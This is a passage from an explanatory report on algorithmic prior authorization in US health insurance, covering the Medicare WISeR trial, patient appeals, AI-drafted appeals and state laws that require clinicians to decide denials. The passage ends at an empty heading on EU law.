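Suppose a vendor refuses a group of doubtful stimulator requests and doctors get 80% of the refusals reversed. The vendor still earns an average of $344 per refusal (20% of $1,720). If a resubmission takes half an hour of a doctor's time at $150 an hour, it costs the vendor $75, so refusing is still profitable. For a $600 injection, the vendor would earn an average of only $12 per refusal and lose money overall. The financial incentive to refuse wrongly is therefore strongest for expensive treatments and for patients whose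 doctors are unlikely to try again.

Profit may not drive any particular decision, and the clinicians who review refusals may ignore it entirely, but CMS could have paid the companies for the cost of their reviews instead of a share of the savings. Medicare already pays its regional contractors this way, according to Hanson's Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

### A rushed start

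CMS launched WISeR six months after announcing it. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, warned CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, because CMS had refused to delay the start.

Ohio doctors still complained of long waits in March. One had waited more than a month and a half for the tracking number that goes on the claim. Medicare's claims system generates these numbers in batches. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) says this can take 24 to 36 hours even when everything works. Delays after approval limit the benefit of approving requests instantly.

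Other vendors had similar trouble. In February CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey vendor, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. It told Zyter, the Arizona vendor, that it had learned that no decision letters were going out. EFF found a status report that mentions one request left unanswered for 83 days. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start, and said it was meeting deadlines by the end of February.

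In Washington, the state hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April. Approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to complete in about two weeks, according to *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office. The University of Washington's medical system waited an average of 15 to 20 days for answers and had almost 100 patients waiting for epidural injections. Virtix Health, the state's vendor, let only the employee who submitted a request track it, so a request could stall when that employee was away.

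Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman with severe back pain, was one of the patients who had to wait. Virtix refused his injection on March 4 and approved it on March 30, more than seven weeks after his doctor first requested it. While he waited, he couldn't drive or leave the house. He offered to pay for the injection himself, but his provider wouldn't accept the money while it was contesting the refusal. He could walk again after the injection.

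Hospitals have their own reasons to dislike prior authorization, and Cantwell opposes the trial, so neither is a neutral source. But CMS's internal records also show that vendors missed the three-day deadline for a significant number of requests. These early reports can't show how much of the delay came from a bad launch and how much will last.

Finance Committee Democrats add that vendors often meet the deadline by refusing a request, which forces the doctor to resubmit it and wait again. They give no figures, but vendors could plausibly do well on timeliness this way while patients wait longer. Measuring the time from the first request to the final decision would show the full delay.

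### How many requests did vendors refuse?

Two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to the records EFF obtained. One of them, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved. In March CMS wrote to Virtix about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions", and EFF reports that the agency required a corrective action plan.

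Comparing the 20,000 refusals with the 207,500 people who received these services across all six states in all of 2024 may make refusals seem more common than they are, because some patients need several treatments a year and a request that the vendor refuses twice may count as two refusals. CMS also deliberately chose services that it thinks doctors overuse, so many of the refusals may have been right.

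### Human review in Texas

The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* summarizes a Washington Post report that gives figures for Texas. About 62% of requests were approved at first, and 84% were approved after physicians reviewed the rest. Of every 100 requests, 38 were not approved at first, and physicians approved 22 of those, or 58%.

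This is encouraging evidence that the physicians weren't just confirming the first result. If they had been, 22 more patients in every 100 would have gone without approval. Their review appears much more careful than the 1.2-second reviews that patients allege at Cigna.

But the 22 approvals may not be corrections of software errors. A cautious vendor may have programmed its software to approve only the clearest requests and send the rest to a physician, in which case the software worked as intended. Some doctors may also have supplied missing records before the second decision, as they often do on appeal.

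We also don't know whether the physicians were right about the 16 requests they still refused. The figures cover only one vendor in one state over a short period.

CMS already audits its vendors' decisions, so it could run a controlled test by hiding the software's result from reviewers for a random half of requests.

Washington has the same rule about clinicians as Texas, yet Virtix refused more than half of the requests it reviewed there. That figure is probably best compared with the 38% of requests that failed at first in Texas, since it may not reflect later reversals. The requests may also have differed between the two states. Still, the gap is a reason to look at how each vendor reviews requests, not only whether a clinician takes part.

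### Fewer treatments

The best evidence on WISeR's effects is a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, published in JAMA in October 2026. They used a large database of electronic health records to compare traditional Medicare patients in the six states with those elsewhere, from two years before the launch to six months after it. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* summarizes their estimates. The raw changes in the table come from Levin-Scherz's *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (2026), and the third column of figures is calculated from them.

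| | Change in trial states | Change in other states | Trial states relative to others | Researchers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% | −18% | −15% |
| Other WISeR services | −22% | −4% | −19% | about −20% |
| Services planned for WISeR but never included | −2% | +5% | −7% | no significant change |

The last row helps check whether something other than WISeR reduced treatment in the six states. Another cause, such as a shortage of surgeons, would probably have reduced these services too. They fell by 7% relative to other states, which could be chance, so the check doesn't completely rule out another cause. But most of the drop in the other two rows is probably due to WISeR.

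The effect on injections faded quickly, from about 21% in the first quarter to about 9% in the second. For the other services, it fell from 21% to 18%. Vendors may have cleared their backlogs, and doctors may have learned what to put in a request. Barnett, a physician, thinks doctors may be adapting rapidly and asks whether the extra work is worth "what might be relatively little change in who gets care".

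Neprash says the study can't show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. A 15% drop could consist entirely of useless injections, or it could include many that patients like Edgerly needed. It could also include injections that doctors never requested because they didn't want to do the paperwork, which nobody would count as refusals.

The study doesn't measure the effect of AI, either. It compares states that have prior authorization with states that mostly don't, so human reviewers working without AI might have produced the same drop. To find out what AI adds, CMS would need to run the same program without it in some places.

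### Skin substitutes and the government's case

CMS argues that unnecessary procedures waste public money and expose patients to pain, bleeding and infection for no benefit. With prior authorization, doctors also know in advance that Medicare will pay if they bill correctly. Senator Mike Crapo, a Republican, defended the trial in the Congressional Record (2026) and stressed that clinicians and not machines make the final decision when a problem arises.

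Skin substitutes are his main example of waste. KFF finds that traditional Medicare spent $510 million on them in 2019 and $10.3 billion in 2024, when they made up 83% of all spending on WISeR services. The health department's inspector general had reported unusual billing and several cases of fraud. Crapo told the Senate that "it doesn't even take a technological machine" to see that something is wrong. That is true, but it is a weak argument for using AI.

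Most of the increase in spending came from higher prices. The number of patients who received skin substitutes rose from 60,900 to 98,000, while the average payment per service rose from $2,300 to $21,200. Prior authorization can prevent unnecessary treatments, but it doesn't lower prices. In January 2026, CMS separately cut the price nationwide from an average of $1,470 per square centimeter in 2024 to about $127.

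CMS expects the new price to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90%. At 2024 spending levels, that cut would leave about $3 billion a year in national spending on all WISeR services. The six states have 19% of traditional Medicare's members, so their share would be roughly $580 million. If WISeR reduced that by 20%, it would save less than $120 million a year, before CMS paid the vendors. That is about 0.3% of what Medicare's Part B, which covers outpatient care, spends in those states. The estimate also doesn't subtract what hospitals spend on extra staff to file requests.

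Democrats point out that skin substitutes make up less than 1% of the requests in Washington. Most of the patients who have to wait are seeking treatment for chronic pain or incontinence. Senator Patty Murray, a Democrat from Washington, objects most to paying contractors a percentage of the care they deny.

The price cut addresses most of the spending that CMS and Crapo cite as the reason for the trial. Some of the case for reviewing treatments remains, because a surgeon can still implant a stimulator in someone who won't benefit. But that case is about pain treatment, where fraud is a less convincing explanation for the spending and a wrongful refusal does more harm.

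### What Congress has done

On May 12, 2026, GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded that WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. That conclusion gave opponents a limited time to seek a repeal vote that the Senate minority couldn't block. On July 16 the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up the repeal, with no Republican voting in favor.

Republicans aren't united behind the trial, though. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or any similar program in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the trial running. That law expires on December 11, 2026, so opponents could try again in the next spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027, and a House Democratic task force has recommended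 ending WISeR. A standalone repeal bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and services to the trial. A planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, air ambulances and MRI scans as possible additions. Some decisions about these services would be much more urgent than the ones vendors struggled to make on time in early 2026.

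## How does automation change appeals?

In Medicare's trial, a doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times. Patients with private coverage depend more on formal appeals. Regulators wrote most of the appeal rules with human decisions in mind. Software has since made it easier to refuse care, and language models are now making it easier to appeal.

### Who decides, and by when

The table combines the Department of Labor's guide to employer plans, CMS's *Coverage Appeals* (2025), which covers marketplace plans, and Medicare's web page *Appeals in Medicare health plans*. The four-month limit comes from Triage Cancer's *Internal vs. External Appeals*, though some states allow longer.

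| | Employer plan | Marketplace plan | Medicare Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to file the first appeal | 180 days | 180 days | 65 days |
| Who decides it | A new reviewer for the plan | The insurer | The insurer |
| Deadline if the patient hasn't had the care | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Deadline if only payment is in dispute | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Deadline if urgent | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
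| How the case reaches an outside reviewer | The patient asks within four months | The patient asks within four months | The insurer must forward it |
| Outside reviewer's deadline | 45 days, or 72 hours if urgent | 45 days, or 72 hours if urgent | 30 days before care, 60 for payment, 72 hours if urgent |
| What comes next | Court | Court | A Medicare judge, an appeals council, then federal court |

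Dana's employer plan could take 15 days to refuse her scan and 30 days to reject her appeal, and the outside reviewer could take another 45. That makes 90 days, plus the time she and her doctor need to write their requests. This is long enough to complete the plan's six weeks of physical therapy twice. If her doctor tells the plan the case is urgent, each decision is due within 72 hours, and she can ask for the internal and outside reviews at the same time.

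The outside reviewer's decision binds the insurer. But in employer and marketplace plans, outside review mostly covers disputes about medical judgment, so if the plan refuses Dana's claim because the imaging center filed it late, she normally can't take that refusal to an outside reviewer. (Some older employer plans don't have to offer outside review at all.)

In employer and marketplace plans, the plan or insurer usually pays for the outside review. A plan that hires its own reviewers under the federal process chooses the firms, but it generally has to contract with at least three and rotate cases among them, which makes the payment less of a concern.

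An insurer can also fail to obey a binding decision. Zotec Partners' *Defendant's Fifth Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026), a court filing by a billing company, gives an example from the federal arbitration system for out-of-network doctors' bills. In July 2024 an arbitrator awarded a Connecticut plastic surgery practice $31,500 from Cigna. Cigna had 30 days to pay but still hadn't paid two years later, when a federal judge ruled for the practice. But a federal appeals court covering Texas has held that doctors can't sue to enforce these awards. These cases concern doctors' fees rather than patients' appeals, but in either system a binding decision means little if nobody can enforce it.

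An insurer can decide an appeal quickly without reviewing it carefully. Ziegler's *AI-Generated Denials*, a 2026 article in the *Columbia Law Review*, describes the case of Carol Clemens, one of the patients suing UnitedHealth. According to the lawsuit, the company stopped paying for her nursing facility after ten days, although she couldn't eat solid food or walk without help. She appealed, and the company rejected the appeal a day later. She went home, fell within three days and suffered a severe brain bleed.

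Medicare Advantage patients in her position can also ask a Quality Improvement Organization, an outside group that works for Medicare, for an immediate review.

### Faster answers and specific reasons

Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage and Medicaid plans have had to answer urgent prior authorization requests within 72 hours and other requests within seven days. CMS (2024) excluded drugs and marketplace plans from these limits. The limits don't apply to private employer plans either, so Dana's insurer still has 15 days.

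Under another part of the rules, insurers on the federal marketplace do have to give a specific reason for each refusal. CMS chose not to define "specific", but *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, quotes the agency's examples. An insurer could cite a plan provision or its coverage criteria, explain how the records fell short, or describe why the care isn't necessary. Because CMS offered these as possibilities, an insurer might argue that a citation is enough. With only a citation, a doctor would know which rule the patient didn't meet, but not which fact the insurer thought was missing.

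From January 2027, the same insurers must let doctors' software look up which documents a request needs. If Dana's insurer did this too, it would help her more than a faster appeal, because her doctor could see, before sending the request, that it needs to say whether her knee locks.

### Why few people appeal

The Commonwealth Fund (2026), a health policy foundation, surveyed privately insured adults between July and October 2025. One in five said that in the past year an insurer had refused care a doctor recommended for them or a relative, according to the American Hospital Association's *Survey finds 1 in 5 privately insured adults reported coverage denials* (2026). Only about half of them had appealed.

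Half is still far more than the 11.5% of denials that patients and doctors appeal in Medicare Advantage or the 0.3% in marketplace plans. People probably remember the denials that mattered to them, while insurers also count duplicate bills and other denials that patients never hear about. Some people may also think of a complaint by phone as an appeal. In 2023, KFF found that only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance had filed a formal appeal.

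Many people in the Commonwealth Fund survey who didn't appeal were unsure whether they had the right to, or whether it would make any difference. Only 40% of the people KFF surveyed, and 34% of the marketplace customers among them, believed they could take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Insurers reported at least 5,881 outside appeals by marketplace customers in 2024, about one for every 14,000 denials.

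Doctors have their own reasons for not appealing. Ziegler cites an American Medical Association survey in which 67% said they didn't expect to win and 55% said they lacked the time or staff. But Medicare Advantage insurers reverse about 80% of the denials that patients and doctors appeal. The doctors who expected to lose may have been thinking of other insurers, or may not have known how often appeals succeed.

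Denial letters can make it harder to appeal. Ziegler cites a 2018 government report of audits in which nearly half of Medicare Advantage insurers had sent incorrect or incomplete letters. The rules also let an employer plan leave its medical reasoning out of the letter if it offers to send an explanation free on request, so Dana may have to write once to find out why the plan refused her scan and again to appeal.

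Illness and worries about money make appealing harder. Medicare Advantage allows 65 days to appeal, and a patient recovering from a stroke could easily spend most of them in a hospital or nursing facility. In *AI Denials & AI Appeals*, a patient advocate's newsletter, Unell (2026) reports that some people who appealed said their provider had threatened to send the bill to a collection agency while they waited for a decision.

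### Contesting a hidden prediction

Patients may also not know that software was involved. A legal aid attorney quoted by Ziegler said that the algorithm's report "is never communicated with clients". Insurers often refuse to share this information because they consider it proprietary. Patients who don't know about a forecast can't point out anything it omitted.

Suppose Dana's insurer stops paying for her rehabilitation on day 17 because of a forecast based on how long similar patients stayed. She can still contest the decision, because what her plan covers doesn't depend on those patients' stays. She should ask for her file first. According to the Department of Labor, an employer plan must give her free copies of the documents it used to decide her claim and, if she asks, identify any medical expert it consulted. A printed forecast seems to qualify as one of those documents, though the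 insurer might still call the formula behind it a trade secret.

Dana's therapist can then describe how Dana differs from the average patient. Perhaps she lives alone and can't yet climb the stairs to her bedroom. If the insurer replies that similar patients went home after 17 days, it hasn't responded to her argument. She doesn't need to prove that the forecast was badly made.

In Medicare Advantage, an outside reviewer may be able to see more than the patient can. Ziegler explains that the insurer has to send the reviewer the case file and the tools it used to review the request. C2C, the company that does these reviews, also considers anything new that the patient sends, according to its *Medicare Appeals and Your Rights*. The reviewer could notice if the refusal came on exactly the day the software had forecast.

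A better letter would spare patients much of this work. For Dana's scan, it could read:

> Your plan covers a knee MRI after six weeks of physical therapy, or immediately if your knee locks. We received two pages of your records. They show two weeks of therapy and don't mention locking. A computer program recommended refusal, and Dr. Lee read both pages and agreed. If your knee locks, your doctor can send us the note that records it. You have 180 days to appeal.

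Employer plans' denial letters already have to identify the relevant plan provision and describe any missing information. The Department of Labor's list of required contents doesn't include how many pages the reviewer read or what the software recommended. The page count may be the most useful detail to include, because it could reveal that the insurer received only two of the forty pages the doctor sent.

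### Why errors that save money persist

Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses care that would have cost it an amount C. A share a of these patients appeal, a share w of the appeals succeed, and each appeal costs the insurer h to handle. On average, it saves:

saving per wrongful denial = C × (1 − a × w) − a × h

The insurer's part of Dana's scan is $240. If 10% of patients appeal, 80% of those win and each appeal costs $100 to handle, the insurer saves an average of $211 per wrongful denial. It would lose money only if more than 82% of patients appealed. On a hospital admission that costs $11,000, the amount CVS estimated it saved per denial, the insurer would save money even if everyone appealed, because one patient in five would lose, and the $11,000 saved on that patient is more than the $500 cost of handling all five appeals.

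Apart from the $240 and the $11,000, these inputs are assumptions, and the formula leaves out fines, poor ratings and customers who switch plans. But an insurer that loses an appeal usually pays only what it already owed, so the appeal itself does little to discourage the next wrongful denial.

Appealing makes much less financial sense for the patient. If Dana's chance of winning were 34%, the overturn rate in marketplace plans, an appeal over $240 would be worth about $82 on average. An hour of her doctor's time costs more than that. She might reasonably give up even though she is right, and the insurer would then have no reason to find out that its software had missed the line about her knee.

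### Appeals written by AI

AI could change this by making appeals much less work. Stanford Health Policy describes tools that flag the denials most likely to be overturned and language models that can draft an appeal from the relevant parts of the medical record. Unell suggests that a model could also draw on past reversals by regulators. For example, if California's regulator has overturned an insurer's demand for an X-ray before an MRI, the model could reuse the regulator's reasoning in another patient's appeal.

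Independent evidence on how often AI-written appeals succeed is hard to find. Neither Stanford Health Policy nor Unell gives a success rate, and a figure from a company that sells such a tool would be difficult to interpret. *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (Potter, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg analysis of 2025 data from five large insurers, in which patients won about half of their prior authorization appeals overall and nine in ten in some plans. A 70% success rate could therefore be good or bad, depending on which plans the tool's customers have. People who seek out such a tool may also have unusually strong cases.

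The success rate of appeals might fall if AI tools are useful. Of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials, patients and doctors now appeal about 115 and win about 93. Suppose AI raises the number of appeals to 300, and 45% of them succeed. The success rate would drop from 81% to 45%, but 135 patients would win instead of 93. A fair test would offer the tool to a random half of patients with denials, then compare how many people in each half got care that their plan should have covered.

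AI drafts can also contain mistakes. If a model makes up a symptom, such as a locking knee, Dana's doctor could sign a false statement, so somebody has to check the letter against the chart. A model can't supply facts that nobody wrote down, so it will probably help patients with thorough records more than those who go to a different clinic each time.

### When insurers answer with software

Insurers can use the same models to read and answer appeals. In an employer plan, the person who decides an appeal can't be the one who made the first decision or that person's subordinate, and must give the first decision no weight. Running the same program again would be a poor substitute for this review, because a program that missed a detail in the patient's chart would probably miss it again. A new reviewer could also miss it if the program summarizes the chart for both reviewers.

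If AI made marketplace appeals ten times as common, there would be about 2.6 million a year, or 3% of denials. Insurers could handle the increase with software, but outside review would be harder to expand because it relies on medical experts. If the same share of rejected appeals went to outside review, the number of those reviews would rise from about 6,000 to 60,000.

Insurers usually pay for these reviews, so they might become more careful about which claims they refuse. If a review costs $500, for example, refusing Dana's $240 scan makes no financial sense once she is likely to request one. But insurers could also start paying for care their plans don't cover to avoid the fee, then raise premiums to recover the cost. Patients who don't use AI would still have the same chances as before. An insurer that learned to recognize AI-written appeals could settle those quickly and keep refusing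 everyone else.

### What platform users in Europe get

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives users some protections that many American patients lack. A platform that removes a post must tell the user if it used automation to decide. She then has at least six months to complain to the platform, which can't settle the complaint by automation alone. She can also take the case to a certified outside body at little or no cost, and the platform pays the body's fees if she wins.

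The outside body's decision doesn't bind the platform, so American outside review is stronger in that respect. US rules also generally require a medical professional to take part in appeals about medical judgment. But Dana may not be able to get outside review of an administrative denial, while a European user can get it for an ordinary dispute over a deleted post.

The European Commission reports that outside bodies overturned 52% of disputed decisions, while platforms overturned only 30%. This suggests that outsiders catch mistakes that companies don't find or don't admit, although users may take only their strongest cases to an outside body. The gap is a good argument for giving patients an easy route to an outside reviewer. But we can't use it to predict how many health claims such a reviewer would approve, because medical evidence and plan rules are so different from posts and platform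 policies.

KFF couldn't calculate how often outside reviewers overturned marketplace plans' denials nationally in 2024, because CMS withholds small counts.

### Proposals for better appeals

Ziegler argues that Medicare's rules focus too much on how insurers make decisions and too little on whether patients get the care they are owed. She points out that insurers already say a person reviews every denial based on medical necessity, so requiring such a review may change little. She wants CMS to penalize inaccurate denials and to publish more about each Medicare Advantage plan, including which services it denies and why, and why it reverses denials on appeal. Insurers can currently combine several plans under one contract when they report their figures.

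She hopes that patients will avoid plans with many denials, and that insurers will behave better when they know others are watching. CMS has worried about "data overload" and patients who can't see how the figures apply to them. That worry is reasonable, because a healthy 70-year-old choosing a plan in the fall doesn't know that she will break her hip in March. Regulators and researchers could make better use of the data than patients can, if they don't treat every denial as a mistake.

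Her proposal for denial letters seems more likely to help individual patients. Insurers would have to give reasons specific to each patient, which shouldn't be difficult if they have considered that patient's case. Stanford Health Policy suggests that AI could help write clearer explanations. But a language model can produce a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the decision, so the model should work from what the reviewer recorded at the time.

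Ziegler would also fund community groups to teach Medicare patients how to appeal. The Commonwealth Fund wants Congress to restore money for consumer assistance programs, which can file appeals on patients' behalf. Caseworkers cost more than a chatbot, but they can phone the hospital for a missing record and continue the appeal when the patient is too ill to. Neither proposal includes an estimate of how many more patients would win.

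Regulators could also copy Medicare Advantage and make other insurers forward every appeal they reject to outside reviewers. In 2024, marketplace insurers upheld about 166,000 denials on appeal, roughly 28 times the number of outside appeals they reported. Forwarding them all would greatly increase the reviewers' workload, but patients wouldn't have to apply a second time. It wouldn't help the far larger number of patients who never file a first appeal.

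### Learning from reversals

Suppose a faulty rule denies 1,000 patients knee scans that their plan should cover. If 100 of them appeal and 80 win, the other 920 still have wrongful denials.

To fix this, the insurer has to record why it reversed each denial. If the rule was wrong, the insurer should correct it and reopen the other 920 cases without waiting for appeals, since many patients will have missed the deadline. If the doctor left out a fact, adding a question to the request form may be enough. If the patient got worse after the refusal, there may be nothing to correct. Ziegler's proposal to report the reasons for reversals would let CMS check whether insurers had followed up.

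Retraining the software on reversed denials is riskier, because the 900 denials that nobody appealed may still be treated as correct. The model could also learn to approve scans for patients who tend to appeal, while still refusing people with the same injury but less help appealing.

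## What do laws require a human to decide?

An appeal can correct a denial only if someone files it. Lawmakers have also tried to regulate the original decision, mostly by requiring a clinician to make or review it. The rules depend on the patient's type of coverage, and for many people with employer coverage, no applicable rule mentions software.

### Medicare Advantage

Since January 2024, federal rules have limited how Medicare Advantage plans may use algorithms in coverage decisions. A decision about medical necessity must be "based on the circumstances of each specific individual", in wording quoted by the Kansas Legislative Research Department. A physician or another health professional with relevant expertise must review every medical necessity denial.

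Suppose Dana's mother is recovering in a nursing facility, and her plan's software forecasts a 17-day stay. The insurer may use the forecast to plan her discharge, but it can't stop paying on day 17 based on the forecast alone. (CMS's 2024 guidance gives a very similar example.) The insurer has to consider her own condition, such as whether she can get to the bathroom without help. If UnitedHealth's account of nH Predict is accurate, the company already works this way, so its dispute with patients is more about what its staff did than what the rules require.

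Insurers also have to publish the internal criteria they rely on, including any algorithmic tools. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* summarizes an article by Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University. Oliva calls the rules progress but thinks they leave important questions open, such as how free a reviewer must be to overrule the software and how much an insurer must reveal about a model's design and testing.

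In November 2024 CMS proposed that plans must also provide services equitably, whether a person or an automated system is involved, but it left this out of the final rule in April 2025. An older rule for private Medicaid plans requires "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision to deny care. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it would be hard to argue that a computer program is an individual.

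### What state laws add

Seven states passed laws on AI in health insurance in 2026, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). The requirements for insurers vary by state, and many laws combine several.

Some laws let only clinicians refuse care. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician competent in the relevant medical issues must decide, after considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The plan must also give the doctor the name and direct phone number of the person responsible for a refusal. Reviewers may be less willing to sign denials in rapid succession if doctors can call to ask about them.

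The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0656* requires a "clinical peer" to make any refusal, meaning someone in the same profession and a similar specialty as the people who usually treat the condition. An eye doctor couldn't refuse Dana's knee scan, for example, though software could still approve it.

Other laws control what information the software uses. Since October 2026, the Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) has required insurers that use AI for prior authorization to base decisions on the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The AI must not "rely on a group dataset", while California only forbids relying "solely" on one. Taken literally, Alabama's wording would rule out almost any statistical model, because such models learn from data on groups of patients. The legislature probably meant to stop insurers from refusing a patient's care just because similar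 patients didn't need it.

Insurers can formally comply with Alabama's law easily, because a representative can attest that the insurer follows the rules based on "reasonable reliance" on its own policies and its vendors. Fines are at most $5,000 per violation, less than half of what CVS estimated it saved on one denied hospital admission. The state can impose them only for repeat violations that amount to a general business practice. A much more serious threat is that the state can also suspend an insurer's license for such violations.

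Disclosure laws are weaker still. The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) requires insurers to disclose whether they use AI to review authorization requests. The requirement starts in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. A general notice would not help Dana much, because most large insurers use AI somewhere and she needs to know what the software did with her own request.

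KFF reports that the Texas insurance commissioner can inspect an insurer's automated decision system at any time. Inspection could be more useful than a notice, because an inspector could feed in a file that mentions a locking knee and see how the system handles it. The department would need the staff and the interest to do this. Texas also bars insurers from using AI to make medical necessity denials.

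The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), in force since June, requires larger insurers to report the percentage of their prior authorization denials that were "aided by artificial intelligence". The first reports were due on October 1, 2026. But the law doesn't define "aided". If a language model summarized Dana's chart before a nurse refused her scan, insurers might disagree about whether to count that denial. The law also doesn't require insurers to report how many AI-aided denials were later reversed, and it doesn't clearly require the commissioner to publish the AI percentages.

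### "Sole" and "only"

Many laws say that AI can't be the "sole" basis for a denial, which is a weaker rule than saying that only a clinician may deny care. Suppose software recommends refusing a patient's scan, and a clerk checks that the form is complete before sending the letter. The insurer could argue that AI wasn't the sole basis for the denial, even though no clinician made the decision.

Nebraska's law uses the "sole basis" wording, according to the Kansas researchers. Washington and Iowa ban AI as the sole means or basis for a denial and separately require a qualified person to make the denial.

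California's and Alabama's laws are stricter than summaries often suggest. The Kansas researchers describe California's law as a ban on AI as the "sole means" of denying care, and PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* describes Alabama's in much the same way. But Alabama's law requires that a physician or other competent professional "always" make the decision to deny, delay or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity.

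Even the stricter wording can't guarantee a careful review, because a doctor who clicks "confirm" has, in a sense, made the decision. California and Washington reduce this problem by listing what the clinician must consider, so a 1.2-second review would be hard to defend there. But neither law sets a minimum review time or requires proof that the reviewer opened the chart. Illinois expressly allows software to refer a case to a clinician "for a potential adverse determination", so the clinician may start with the software's suggestion.

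A minimum review time would be a crude solution, since a reviewer could leave a file open without reading it. Regulators could learn more from computer logs that show which pages the reviewer opened. A 2026 bill in the Louisiana Legislature would make a denial presumptively invalid if AI "materially contributed" to it, unless the insurer could show that it had reached the decision independently. This would give insurers a strong reason to keep good records, though it might also encourage them to deny that AI had contributed.

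California bans software from delaying care. Read literally, the ban might cover software that approves 80 clear requests at once and sends 20 to a nurse, because those 20 patients wait longer. Yet automatic approval is one of the safest uses of the technology. Illinois and Washington avoid most of this doubt by expressly allowing software to approve requests.

### Denials that the laws miss

The four statutes below all reserve medical necessity denials for clinicians, but they don't cover the same software or the same stages of review.

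| | Covers fixed rules as well as AI | Covers reviews after care |
|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois | Yes | Yes |
| Washington | Yes | No |
| Alabama | Probably | No |

Cigna's PxDx compares codes on claims for care that patients have already had, so the rules in Washington and Alabama wouldn't apply to it. Alabama also defines AI as a system that can improve from experience "without significant human oversight". A model that doesn't change after training may not meet that definition, so the insurer might not have to follow the rule about individual history, though a clinician would probably still have to make the denial.

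The biggest gap in these laws is administrative denials. Medical necessity accounts for only about 5% of the reasons marketplace insurers give for refusing claims. If the imaging center leaves out Dana's authorization number, software can refuse the claim in most states without anyone looking at it.

Requiring a person to check all of these denials would be wasteful. Marketplace insurers issued 85 million denials in 2024, and spending five minutes on each would take about 3,700 people working full-time for a year, many of whom would only be confirming that bills were duplicates. It would make more sense to check samples and require a person to review a denial whenever a provider says the software has made a factual mistake, such as using the wrong taxpayer number.

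### Employer plans

If Dana is in a self-funded employer plan, as most workers with employer coverage are, ERISA may keep her state's AI law from protecting her. Illinois excludes these plans from its definition of a health care plan, but it applies some of its rules to companies that review requests for those plans. KFF expects ERISA to override state AI laws on claims review, so Illinois's rules for those companies might not survive a legal challenge.

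The Labor Department hasn't explained what ERISA's requirement of "full and fair" review means when software is used. An employer that doesn't want to wait for an explanation could write California's rules into its contract with the company that handles its claims.

Federal regulators have acted against at least one automated claims process. The Labor Department's case against the claims administrator it accused of denying claims in bulk ended in a settlement that included a fund to compensate patients for improper denials. The case relied on ERISA's ordinary rules for claims and for people who manage benefit plans, so a law can cover automated denials without mentioning AI.

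Most of the state laws are too new to judge by their results. California's has applied since January 2025, and the state's regulator can penalize each failure to comply. The regulator must also discuss compliance in its periodic reports on each plan. Those reports could become some of the best public evidence of how insurers apply a human-review law, if the regulator examines actual decisions as well as written policies.

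Many insurers also pledged in 2025 that medical professionals would review prior authorization denials involving clinical questions. A pledge can cover plans that state law can't. But it is voluntary, and insurers already said that clinicians reviewed these denials, so it may not have changed much.

### The federal push to override state laws

The Trump administration wants Congress to replace many state AI laws with a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that, as of late November 2026, the administration had acted only through measures that are not statutes. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July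 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's general AI act.

EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. An order to sue a state doesn't repeal its law, but it can still have an effect. Colorado replaced its general AI act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. That year the state also passed a law requiring a clinician to review medical necessity denials.

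In 2025, Congress tried and failed to ban state AI regulation for ten years. A draft bill in June 2026 would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The narrower FRONTIER Act, sponsored by one Republican and one Democrat, would have stopped states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including outside audits, but kept state rules for companies that use AI. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed a version that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

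An insurer that buys claims software is a user, so laws that require a clinician would probably survive either version. This is less clear for an insurer that builds its own software, as CVS did with its approval model, because a court might treat it as a developer too. States also have some protection under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which normally prevents federal statutes from overriding state insurance law unless those statutes specifically concern insurance.

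Congress had not passed a bill to override these laws by early December 2026, so state insurance departments can still enforce them. Democrats will control the House from January, which makes a broad override less likely.

### What EU law requires

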